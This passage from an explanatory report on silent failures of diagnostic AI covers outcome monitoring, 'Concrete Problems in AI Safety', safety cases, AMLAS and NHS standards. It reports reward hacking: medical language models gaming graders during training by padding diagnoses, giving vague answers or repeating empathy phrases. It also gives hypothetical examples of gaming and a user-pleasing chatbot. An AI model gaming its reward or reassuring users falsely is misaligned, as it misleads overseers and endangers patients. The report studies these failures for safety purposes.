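Starting with the patients who turned out to have the disease takes much less work. A hospital can look up what the tool reported earlier for each confirmed cancer or heart attack. In the example, that means checking 60 patients instead of 9,455. This method also finds cases that both the tool and the radiologist missed, which a comparison with the radiologist's report cannot do.

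The result depends on where the diagnoses come from. Pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, is the most reliable way to diagnose cancer, but only patients who had a biopsy have a pathology result. If a screening programme did biopsies only on women the tool had flagged, it would find only the 48 cancers the tool caught and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. To find the other twelve, the programme needs records of cancers diagnosed later, including those diagnosed at other hospitals. A national cancer registry can supply these if the law allows the programme to link its own records to the registry's.

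| Method | What it can reveal about missed disease | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the inputs | Only that misses have become more likely | Days to weeks |
| Watching the positive rate | A large shift in scores, but no individual miss | Weeks to months |
| Comparing with the radiologist's report | Misses that the radiologist caught | Hours to days |
| Re-reading a random sample of clear results | A few misses, if the disease is visible | As soon as the hospital does it |
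| Working back from later diagnoses | Most misses that are eventually diagnosed | Hours to days for heart attacks, one to three years for screening |

The delay matters because the tool stays in use in the meantime. A breast-screening programme that starts using a faulty tool in January may not see a rise in interval cancers until the following year, or later if it invites women every three years. By then the manufacturer may have replaced the faulty version, and the finding would be of little use in judging the new one. Emergency departments can find misses sooner, because a troponin test often reveals a missed heart attack the same day. They could check an ECG tool's misses every month if they kept its results and matched them with the final diagnoses.

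### Pooling results between hospitals

Most hospitals see too few missed cases to learn much alone. If twenty hospitals with the same tool each re-read 500 clear results, the combined sample of 10,000 would contain about 13 missed cancers, while a single hospital's 500 would contain fewer than one on average. Thirteen cases might be enough to notice if most were of one type.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, for this purpose. It collects the results of AI tools from participating sites, compares them with the radiologists' reports and shows each site how its figures compare with others'. A site where agreement is unusually low can then check its scanners or the tool's threshold. But if the tool and the radiologist miss the same finding, the registry counts that as agreement. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists keeps a register of which hospitals use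 which tools, so that a hospital with a problem can contact others that might have it too.

Monitoring will be harder for tools based on generative AI, which can give different answers to the same question. Running an old scan through such a tool again may not reproduce the answer the doctor saw, so the hospital has to save each answer when the tool produces it. The US rules for these products are still under discussion. The FDA (2026) published a paper in August asking for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

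## What does "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" add to medicine?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems that they thought engineers could start working on at once. Their main example was a robot that cleans offices. They mention medicine only briefly, but one of their examples is a silent failure of a diagnostic tool.

### Accidents and their causes

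Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The chest X-ray network that missed almost every case of fluid in the lungs at a new hospital would fit this definition if a hospital used it on patients. A single cancer missed by a diagnostic tool fits less well, because the tool's stated sensitivity already allows for some misses.

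Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. If the designer gives the system the wrong objective, it may cause side effects or find a way to score well without doing the job (reward hacking). If the objective is right but takes a lot of effort to check, the system learns from too few reliable answers (scalable oversight). Even with a good objective, a system can do damage while it experiments, or make bad decisions on data unlike its training data. The medical examples in the table are hypothetical cases from Challen and colleagues (2019).

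| Problem | Cleaning robot | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route | A ventilator keeps oxygen levels up but slowly damages the lungs |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its camera so that it detects no mess | A pump gives heparin, which prevents blood clots, just before each blood test, so only the test results look good |
| Scalable oversight | Cannot ask the owner about every object before throwing it away | An insulin pump needs the patient to report every meal in detail |
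| Unsafe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | A pump tries dangerously large doses of heparin to get faster results |
| Distribution shift | Uses factory cleaning methods in an office | A skin cancer tool trained on lesions that doctors chose to biopsy screens the general public |

### A wrong diagnosis that the system does not flag

In their section on distribution shift, Amodei and colleagues warn that a classifier could make a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that the system does not flag the case for a human. They argue that a model should perform well on unfamiliar data most of the time, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can take a cautious action or request help.

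Sensitivity and specificity measure only how well a model performs. A manufacturer could publish excellent figures for both without testing whether the model's confidence falls at a hospital with different scanners. Current tools would often fail such a test, since none of the nine confidence methods Bungert and colleagues tried was reliable under distribution shift.

Amodei and colleagues point out that a second trained model, added as a safety check, can also fail silently on new data. They add that there may be no time to ask a human. A radiologist can read a mammogram the next day, but the ECG of a patient with a blocked artery needs to be read immediately. For urgent cases, a hospital has to decide beforehand what staff should do when the tool gives no answer.

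### Predicting the error rate at a new hospital

A hospital would like to know a tool's error rate on its own patients before using it. Suppose the tool is wrong for 20% of patients under 50 and 5% of older patients. Younger patients make up 10% of the training data but 40% of the hospital's patients. On test cases with the same mix of ages as the training data, the error rate is

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5%

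but at the hospital it will be

0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 5% = 11%

The hospital can work out the 11% without confirming a single diagnosis of its own. The method, called importance weighting, gives each old test case a weight of

*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

where *x* is the input (here, just the patient's age group), *p*\*(*x*) is how common it is at the hospital, and *p*₀(*x*) is how common it is in the training data. Younger patients get a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4, and older patients get 0.60/0.90 = 2/3. Among 1,000 test cases, the tool makes 20 errors on 100 younger patients and 45 on 900 older ones. The weighted number of errors is 20 × 4 + 45 × 2/3 = 110, or 11% of 1,000. Developers can also use the weights to retrain the model for the hospital's patients.

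The estimate becomes unstable when the two populations differ greatly. If younger patients made up 1% of the training data, 1,000 test cases would include ten of them, each with a weight of 40. One extra error among those ten would raise the estimated error rate by four percentage points.

Importance weighting also relies on the covariate shift assumption,

*p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*)

where *y* is the diagnosis. This says that patients with the same input have the same chance of disease in both places. Suppose that is false because the disease takes a different form in the hospital's younger patients and looks more like healthy tissue. The tool is now wrong for 40% of them, and its real error rate is 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 5% = 19%. The estimate is still 11%, because the hospital calculated it from its patients' ages and the errors on the old test cases, and neither has changed.

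Collecting more scans would correct the estimate only if somebody also found out which patients were ill. Unlabelled scans show how often each kind of image occurs, but not how often it comes from a sick patient. For this reason, Amodei and colleagues call the assumption "untestable" and warn that it could lead to silent failures. A hospital can test the assumption once it has confirmed enough diagnoses of its own, which can take years in cancer screening.

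Some other assumptions are easier to check. A hospital could assume that a disease looks the same everywhere and that only its frequency varies. The tool in the screening example, with a specificity of 95%, would then flag at least 5% of women, even if none had cancer. If it flagged only 3% of many thousands of women at a new site, the assumption would be wrong. A rate of 6% would fit the assumption but not prove it.

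Amodei and colleagues also discuss ways to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data by assuming that errors are independent. Suppose two equally accurate tools give yes-or-no answers, make their errors independently and agree on 82% of cases. If they do better than chance, each must be right 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But two tools that have learned the same shortcut make many of the same errors, so they agree more often and the calculation overestimates their accuracy.

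### A contract for a diagnostic tool

In software engineering, a contract states what a program guarantees and under what conditions. Amodei and colleagues suggest applying the idea to machine learning. Most models have only an implicit contract, that they work if the new data have the same distribution as the training data. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds, so they would prefer weaker conditions that are easier to reason about.

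A contract for a breast screening tool might guarantee a sensitivity of at least 80% for women aged 50 to 70 with no symptoms and no previous breast surgery, on three named models of scanner. Software could check these conditions before showing a result and send any case that doesn't meet them to a radiologist. At Johns Hopkins, this would have helped women with previous surgery or a biopsy clip, who had about twice the usual rate of false alarms.

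A regulator's limits on a product partly serve this purpose. Vara's certificate, for instance, restricts its software to organised screening. A contract would also guarantee a level of performance and state what happens when a condition is not met.

Software cannot check whether the cancers at this hospital look like those in the training data, which is the condition that matters most for silent failures. If the contract omits this condition, its promise may be false, but if the contract includes it, nobody can tell whether the promise applies. Conformal prediction's guarantee has the same weakness.

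### The price of a missed cancer

A tool can also fail on familiar data if its developers chose the wrong objective. The obvious objective is accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, which treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. In the screening example, the tool is correct for 9,491 of 10,000 women, an accuracy of 94.9%. Because accuracy weighs both errors equally, a machine that cleared everybody would score higher, at 99.4%, even though it would miss every cancer.

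A better rule takes account of what each error costs. Let *C*_FN be the cost of a missed cancer (a false negative), *C*_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), and *p* the probability that a woman has cancer. If correct results cost nothing, clearing her has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN, and flagging her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. Flagging is better when

*p* × *C*_FN > (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP

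which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which also maximises accuracy. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A tool built for accuracy would give a woman with a 10% chance of cancer an all-clear, while one using the 1% threshold would send her for further tests.

By the same reasoning, the tool in the example should at least do better than clearing everybody. It finds 48 cancers but raises 497 false alarms, so it meets that standard only if a missed cancer is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher.

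Challen and colleagues call this problem "insensitivity to impact". They discuss a comparison between a skin cancer classifier and dermatologists. Both had trouble telling benign moles from malignant ones, and the dermatologists tended to call doubtful moles malignant. This is safer, but it lowered their accuracy score. A tool that is more accurate than doctors could therefore still be worse for patients.

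The formula helps only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. If Queen of Hearts' scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.05 in Sweden would have meant treating a missed blocked artery as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold, the model would still have missed most of the blocked arteries it missed at the normal one. The formula also treats every missed cancer as equally harmful, although missing an aggressive tumour does far more harm than missing one that barely grows.

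### When the true answer is expensive or late

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when the true outcome can't be checked often. Medicine has this problem because doctors cannot do a biopsy or angiography on every patient whom a tool clears. Developers therefore often train and test on substitutes that are easier to obtain, such as radiologists' reports, which omit some findings.

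Amodei and colleagues suggest combining a few laborious checks with many easy ones. One approach lets the system request the true answer for the cases it would learn most from. In a hospital, these would tend to be cases where the model has low confidence, so some checks would have to be random to find the errors it makes with high confidence.

Another approach, distant supervision, uses facts about a whole group when the answers for individuals are unknown. Suppose researchers estimate from cancer registry data that 60 of the 10,000 women have cancer. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% should find about 48 of them. If it finds only 30, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, and the programme has good reason to investigate even without knowing which women the tool missed.

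Newer research uses AI to help humans supervise other AI. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), which applies this idea to healthcare, mentions methods such as debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge the answer. Debate could help when a patient record is too long for a doctor to read in full, but it cannot reveal a tumour that does not show on the mammogram, because neither model has that information.

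### The problems that seemed remote in 2019

In their framework for clinical AI, Challen and colleagues sorted eleven safety issues by how soon they expected each to matter. Of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they listed only distribution shift as short-term. They listed the other four as long-term because those problems mainly concern systems that act alone and keep learning, and they described all four as "merely theoretical" in medicine at the time.

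The issues they added come from everyday clinical work, such as doctors trusting a tool too much. One of them, the self-fulfilling prediction, is a silent failure that even later outcomes do not reveal. In their example, a system predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, so doctors give them palliative care when they might have tried a cure. The patients die, the records appear to confirm the prediction, and a model retrained on those records makes the same prediction more strongly. Comparing a tool's results with what later happened to patients is the best way to find missed cancers, but here it would make the tool look accurate.

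### What language models have changed

Reward hacking has already occurred in medical AI, at least during training. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case because this sometimes earned points. Vague diagnoses also scored well because the program checking the answers accepted descriptions that fitted many diseases. The researchers then penalised any diagnosis that also matched most of the related but wrong diseases for that case.

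*Doctor-R1* (2025) reports that a model being trained to question patients raised its empathy score by repeating sympathetic phrases while giving little information. The developers could catch this kind of behaviour because they were reading roughly 50 high-scoring conversations a day. *Gazal-R1* (2025) links its model's weaker recall of medical facts to a reward that favoured long answers. All these examples come from training, and nobody was treating patients with the models. But a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the models were improving.

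Similar mistakes could do more harm in systems that recommend treatment. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a reward for early discharge, which could lead a system to send patients home before it is safe. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says that a limit on average harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe. It suggests blocking particular actions outright and leaving final authority with clinicians.

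Language models also brought autonomy to medicine when people began asking general chatbots about their health with no clinician involved. Challen and colleagues had expected autonomy to come later, with AI control of pumps and ventilators. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of the users with an ongoing mental health condition turned to language models for help. Australia's regulator now says that a general-purpose model used for a medical purpose may count as a medical device. Its developer must then either prevent that use or show that it is safe.

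Williams and colleagues propose a standard called alignment plausibility, modelled on the biological plausibility that regulators expect of a new health product. A developer would have to show that the values it chose for a system, the training meant to instil them and the oversight after release are all consistent with good outcomes for a stated use. The values would need to be specific. For example, a therapy chatbot should sometimes withhold reassurance that would help a user keep avoiding a problem, even if the user might prefer to hear it.

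This could be useful for a chatbot that people ask whether a lump is anything to worry about, because a model that has learned to please its users may reassure them too readily. It is much less useful for software that reads scans. When such software misses a tumour, it is usually because the software cannot recognise it, and a good account of the developer's values is little help in estimating how often that happens. Williams and colleagues also admit that the science of measuring alignment is far less developed than the physiology behind biological plausibility.

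### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that accidents come from institutions as well as models. They compare three of the five problems with real cases, including the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their drivers' behavior but rarely did, and US investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". A hospital that stores its tool's results but never compares them with later diagnoses has a similar weakness.

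Raji and Dobbe's medical example is the Oncology Expert Advisor, a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. They present it as a failure of scalable oversight. In their account, privacy laws prevented Watson from accessing patient records, so it relied on guidelines and published studies and could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment in 2018.

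Other sources contradict parts of this. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes a University of Texas audit that found the hospital had run its pilots with its own medical records system. IBM ended support for the tool in September 2016, so a drug from 2018 cannot have contributed to the project's failure. Raji and Dobbe may have confused the MD Anderson tool with Watson for Oncology, a separate product. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that human experts taught Watson for Oncology how to treat each type of patient.

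The known facts about the project support their general argument better than their own version does. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM’s AI Ambitions* (2017), a $2.4 million contract grew to $39 million in payments to IBM, and the problems seem to have been mainly about management and funding. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) puts the total cost at $62.1 million and reports that the hospital skirted procurement rules. Engadget's *watson cancer research runs into trouble* (2017) reports that the project also moved from leukaemia to lung cancer and that Watson was incompatible with new medical records software.

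It is unclear whether the tool gave good advice. According to the trade magazine MM&M, IBM said the tool's recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time, and the auditors gave no opinion on how well it worked.

The change of records software shows how a hospital can break a tool without anyone changing the model. Watson's failure was expensive and very public, so it is a poor example of a silent one, and IBM's agreement with the hospital banned using the tool to treat patients, except for testing. But if doctors had been relying on Watson, a smaller change might have cut off some of its data without their noticing.

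### What patient safety already covered

Much of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* will be familiar to safety engineers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety research largely extends older work on making technology safe. They left out papers that applied to only one field, so their review provides little evidence about medicine.

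"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is most useful to hospitals for its attention to assumptions that nobody can check. Incident reporting begins only when somebody notices that something has gone wrong. Hospital staff who have read the paper can start earlier, by asking the manufacturer what must be true of the hospital's patients for the advertised error rate to apply, and which of those conditions the hospital can verify.

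The paper is weakest on the people who use the tools. Amodei and colleagues write that systems that only make recommendations to humans typically have limited potential to cause harm. The British mammogram experiment suggests that the potential is greater, because readers overlooked more cancers after the tool had missed them. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* treats the clinician and the AI as a single system and recommends recording how staff see, override and respond to the AI's advice. Patient safety teams are better prepared for that work than most AI developers because they already study how errors get past staff and procedures.

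The five problems also leave out the care patients would get without the tool. Software with a poor objective and no reliable way to flag its errors might still help a clinic with no radiologist, while a much better designed tool could do harm if it replaced two good radiologists.

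## What should a safety case show before a tool is used on patients?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For a diagnostic tool, it should show how often the tool will wrongly clear patients at a particular hospital, and that patients will be no worse off overall than they are with their current care. The manufacturer's figures for sensitivity and specificity are part of the evidence, but they do not show what happens to the patients the tool misses.

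Safety cases began in the nuclear industry and spread to Britain's railways, petrochemical plants and armed forces, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. The main alternative is to check that a product follows a list of technical standards. This works well for electrical safety, where engineers know from long experience what goes wrong, but less well for a neural network, because nobody can list in advance the kinds of tumour it will miss. The people who write a safety case must look for the risks themselves and show they have dealt with them.

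### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "no more than 1 in 1,000 women whom this tool clears has breast cancer". The context limits the claim, for example to women aged 50 to 70 whose mammograms come from three named models of scanner. The argument explains why the evidence, such as test results, supports the claim. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not prove, for instance that the cancer registry records nearly every later diagnosis.

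Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the usual way to draw a safety case, called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top of the diagram. Arrows lead down to smaller claims, which split again until each one reaches a piece of evidence. Boxes at the side hold the context and assumptions, and a small diamond marks a claim that is not yet supported. Gaps are easier to spot in the diagram than in a long report, though drawing it does not improve the evidence.

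*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) presents such a diagram for a published system that diagnoses eye disease from three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network maps the tissue in the scan, and another uses the map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The main claim is that the system does at least as well as experts. When eight experts saw only the scans, the system matched the best two and beat the other six. When they also had photographs of the eye and clinical notes, it matched the best five and beat the other three.

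From this example they derived a pattern for other diagnostic tools. Anyone who claims that a model performs well should state the technology, the clinical setting, the benchmark, and the data used for training, validation and testing. A hospital can then question each item. For example, the claim that the eye system works on two makes of scanner is based on 997 test scans from one make and 116 from the other. All the data came from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, so there was no evidence that the system would work elsewhere. Nobody had tested how useful clinicians found the tissue maps, so they marked that claim with a diamond.

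Picardi and Habli acknowledge that their case does not directly address patient safety. A system can match experts on average and still miss urgent disease that the experts would catch. They also leave open how well a system must perform, and whether matching human performance is an acceptable standard.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Picardi and Habli later helped to write AMLAS, a full method for building safety cases, published at the University of York as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Older methods assume that engineers write requirements, then design the product, build it and test it. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that machine learning developers instead go back and forth between gathering data, training models and testing them. AMLAS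 follows that cycle, and a bad result at any stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

| Stage | What developers do | Example for a mammogram tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out what the wider system needs from the model | Find out whether a radiologist checks the clear results |
| 2. Requirements | Turn those needs into measurable targets | Set a maximum miss rate on each type of scanner |
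| 3. Data | Gather relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Include enough women with dense breasts |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it during development | Choose between several networks |
| 5. Verification | Test the finished model on separate data | Measure the miss rate on new mammograms |
| 6. Deployment | Check that the model still meets its targets inside the real system | Connect it to the clinic's scanners and records |

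Paterson and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. In the first stage, they consider how many signs a careful human driver would miss, the braking distance, and the number of pictures the camera takes as the car approaches. They conclude that the software must detect the sign in 95% of the pictures taken within 80 metres. In the second, they turn this and two related requirements into a target for the model, a score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure of how well it finds and locates signs. Missing a sign in one picture is rarely dangerous, because the software can detect it in the next. A mammogram tool has to meet a much stricter target because the patient's next mammogram may be two or three years later.

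Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of why the data stage matters. DeepMind used records that were 93.6% from men to train a model that predicts acute kidney failure, although hospitals would use the model on women too. In another study, a model's error rate fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. A tool's measured miss rate therefore depends partly on how researchers decide who is ill.

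AMLAS covers only the model and takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given, so somebody else has to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable. Paterson and colleagues also designed it mainly for conventional networks, not for large language models.

### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

A hazard is useful in a safety case once it is defined precisely enough to test. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They studied the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. With clinical experts, they defined four dangerous decisions in terms that a computer could look for in intensive-care records.

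| Hazard | How the computer recognises it | How often doctors did it in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Pressure below 55, no vasopressors and almost no fluids | 53.7% of 29,089 decisions |
| High blood pressure driven higher | Pressure above 95 and the maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluids for a patient who probably needs them | Low pressure in both the arteries and the large veins, and no fluids | 54% of 661 |
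| Too much fluid | Normal blood pressure, more than 10 litres of excess fluid, and the maximum fluid dose | 37.4% of 9,409 |

Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 of these dangerous decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty for each dangerous recommendation, which reduced its total to 18,929.

That is 12% fewer than the doctors but still a lot. A penalty makes the program less likely to recommend a dangerous dose but doesn't rule it out, whereas a simple rule could block it. The researchers also counted the decisions in the training data, using the same four definitions as for the penalties, so the program might do worse on new patients. Some of the decisions they counted were probably right. For example, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages and may leave low pressure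 untreated in a dying patient.

Even so, the precise definitions reveal these weaknesses, and a general promise to avoid unsafe doses would not. A missed cancer is harder to test for than untreated low blood pressure, because a computer cannot recognise it immediately.

### A small case for a tool that clears mammograms

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, and two radiologists read every mammogram. The programme wants to let the tool from the earlier screening example clear women without a radiologist. The hazard is that the tool clears a woman who has cancer and nobody checks her mammogram again.

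Hawkins and colleagues suggest the existing system as one basis for deciding how much risk to accept. The programme could therefore claim that screening with the tool would miss at most a few more cancers than two radiologists already do. The limit in the MASAI trial was about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

At its usual threshold, the tool misses 12 of the 60 cancers. If radiologists would also have missed a third of those, as in the Korean study of breast cancer software, the tool adds eight missed cancers. Even if only half of the eight surfaced before the next screening, the programme would exceed the limit of 3.5, so the safety case fails.

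The programme could lower the threshold so that the tool clears only 5,000 women, leaving the other 5,000 to the radiologists. To be cautious, it could count every added miss against the limit, even those the next screening would find. The tool could then miss five cancers and stay within the limit, because radiologists would have found about 3.3 of them. Five misses among 5,000 clear results gives a **miss-rate requirement** that no more than 1 in 1,000 clear results may be wrong.

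The programme should apply the same limit to subgroups in which the tool is more likely to fail, such as women with dense breasts. Otherwise the tool could meet the overall limit while missing many cancers in one group. If there is too little evidence for a group, radiologists can keep reading those women's mammograms.

Under the **deferral** requirement, the tool must pass a mammogram to a radiologist whenever the images are incomplete or fall outside the stated context. Staff can test this before any patient is involved by submitting a blank image, an examination with one view missing and a mammogram from a scanner that is not on the list. The tool fails if it marks any of them "clear". These tests are easy to run, but they do not cover tumours that the tool classifies as healthy tissue with high confidence. No current confidence score catches such errors reliably, so the safety case must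 include them in the miss rate.

Radiologists still read the other 5,000 mammograms, which the tool has not cleared, and a fairly low score might make them less suspicious of a cancer. On **reader behaviour**, the safety case should show that radiologists find at least as many cancers with the tool as without it, including cancers it scored low. An experiment like the British one by Taib and colleagues could test this. If seeing the scores makes readers miss more cancers, the software can hide the scores until after the first reading. The safety case should also consider doctors outside the programme, because a GP who finds a lump should refer the woman even if she has a recent all-clear letter.

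For **monitoring**, the programme has to save every result and link it to later diagnoses. It also needs a **withdrawal** rule, which it should set before anyone has a bad result to explain. Suppose the programme clears 5,000 women a year and stops using the tool after a year with ten or more misses. If the true miss rate is exactly at the limit, with five misses expected a year, chance alone would trigger a withdrawal in about 3% of years. If the rate doubled, the rule would catch it in only 54% of years. Stopping at eight misses would catch a doubling in 78% of years, but would cause a needless withdrawal in 13% of years if the rate were at the limit.

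The programme can follow its withdrawal rule only if it still has enough radiologists. Reading another 5,000 mammograms twice takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds per reading. One small programme could probably find that time, but a country that had cut its number of radiologists might not.

### Three thousand clear results without a miss

Suppose the programme follows up *n* women whom the tool cleared and finds no missed cancers. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To support a limit at 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less when the miss rate is exactly at the limit:

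(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To support a limit of one missed case per 1,000 clear results, the programme needs to follow up about 3,000 clear results and find no misses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the programme finds any misses, it needs to follow up more results.

| Missed cancers found | Clear results needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
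|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A study of 3,000 clear results would also fail many good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through the study without a miss. If the study covers 17,000 clear results and allows up to ten misses, the tool's chance of passing rises to 76%.

The calculation assumes that follow-up finds every missed cancer. If it finds only half, 3,000 clear results without a known miss support a limit of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. In cancer screening, the follow-up also takes years.

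The programme has to decide in advance what counts as a miss. At Johns Hopkins, about 1 in 880 of the women whom Transpara rated as low risk had cancer, so the tool would fail this requirement there, but radiologists also missed almost half of those cancers. In the MASAI trial, radiologists read every mammogram with the tool's help, and there were still 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, some of which nobody could have seen at screening. If the programme counts every later cancer as a miss, it may reject a tool for missing tumours that weren't visible, but if it counts only visible tumours, it has to rely on reviewers' judgement in hindsight. A randomised trial comparing the tool with ordinary care avoids having to choose between these definitions.

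Each subgroup needs 3,000 clear results of its own. If 4% of the women the tool clears have had breast surgery, the programme has to follow up 75,000 clear results to get 3,000 from that group. Testing the tool on known cancers takes far fewer cases. In the example, the tool is allowed to miss 5 of 60 cancers, or 1 in 12. By the rule of three, 36 known cancers without a miss would support that limit, so a developer could test the tool separately on cancers in dense breasts, small tumours and rare types. But known cancers are only the ones that somebody found, and they may be easier to see than the rest.

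### Old data, silent trials and randomised trials

No single study can test all the requirements, so a safety case needs several kinds of evidence. The table orders these kinds by how much they can show about a tool's effect on patients, from least to most.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test on old data from the developer's own hospitals | Whether the tool can detect the disease at all, and which known cases it misses | Whether it works anywhere else |
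| External validation on old data from other hospitals | Unsuitable thresholds and some shortcuts | Problems with this hospital's current patients and equipment |
| Silent trial | Failures on live data, and the local miss rate after follow-up | How staff react to the results |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better or worse, including the effect on staff | Failures in small subgroups or later versions |

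Good results on old data can be misleading. In Gaelzer and colleagues' meta-analysis of ECG tools, sensitivity was much lower in the studies that followed new patients. External validation helps, but researchers usually choose the scans beforehand and remove unusable ones, which a hospital cannot do with future patients.

In a silent trial, the hospital connects the tool to its live data but stores the results where clinicians cannot see them. Patients get their usual care, and the researchers later compare the tool's results with the diagnoses. Such a trial would quickly have shown that the chest X-ray network missed almost every case of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, without affecting any patients. It can also reveal faults outside the model, such as a scanner that sends its images in the wrong format.

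During a silent trial, the tool may flag a cancer on a scan that the radiologists have cleared, and a researcher who reads the stored results might be able to help the woman. Contacting her means that the trial is no longer entirely silent, but ignoring the result could delay her diagnosis by months. The hospital needs to decide before the trial who will review such cases and how soon.

Only studies in which clinicians see the tool's results can measure automation bias. Randomised trials are the best of these, but they are slow and expensive, and even MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, could not rule out a rise in interval cancers. Cheaper tests are still worth doing, because testing the tool on a few dozen well-chosen cancers of a rare type could expose a weakness that a trial of that size would miss.

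### What England requires

England already expects safety cases for hospital software. Under the standard DCB0129, a manufacturer has to assess the clinical risks of its product, keep safety records and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under a second standard, DCB0160, each hospital or other organisation that uses the product has to assess the risks of using it in its own setting.

The results go into a clinical safety case report. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a manufacturer can use one report for all its customers, but every hospital has to produce its own. The hospital can ask for the manufacturer's report but cannot rely on it alone, according to Shahidipour's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026). NHS guidance states that meeting ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks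 of medical devices, does not replace meeting DCB0129.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health organisations must "have regard to" the current versions of the two standards, which is weaker than having to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements. Parliament has since allowed new standards to require compliance (from July 2025) and to bind IT suppliers (from February 2026). NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

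The current standards date from 2018 and do not set a maximum miss rate or require a silent trial. NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, but DCB0129, NHS England's *Clinical risk management: its application in the manufacture of health IT systems* (2018), is still active.

Many hospitals do not follow the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations about their digital tools, most of which were probably not AI. Of the tools with usable data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and about 70% had none. The study counted documents, so it does not show how many tools were unsafe or how good the existing safety cases were.

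Oskrochi and colleagues also mention an error that shows why ordinary software needs checking. QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of heart attack and stroke, gave some patients the wrong score because its software matched medical codes incorrectly. After the error was found, doctors had to review seven years' worth of patients.

### Bias, paperwork and unknown hazards

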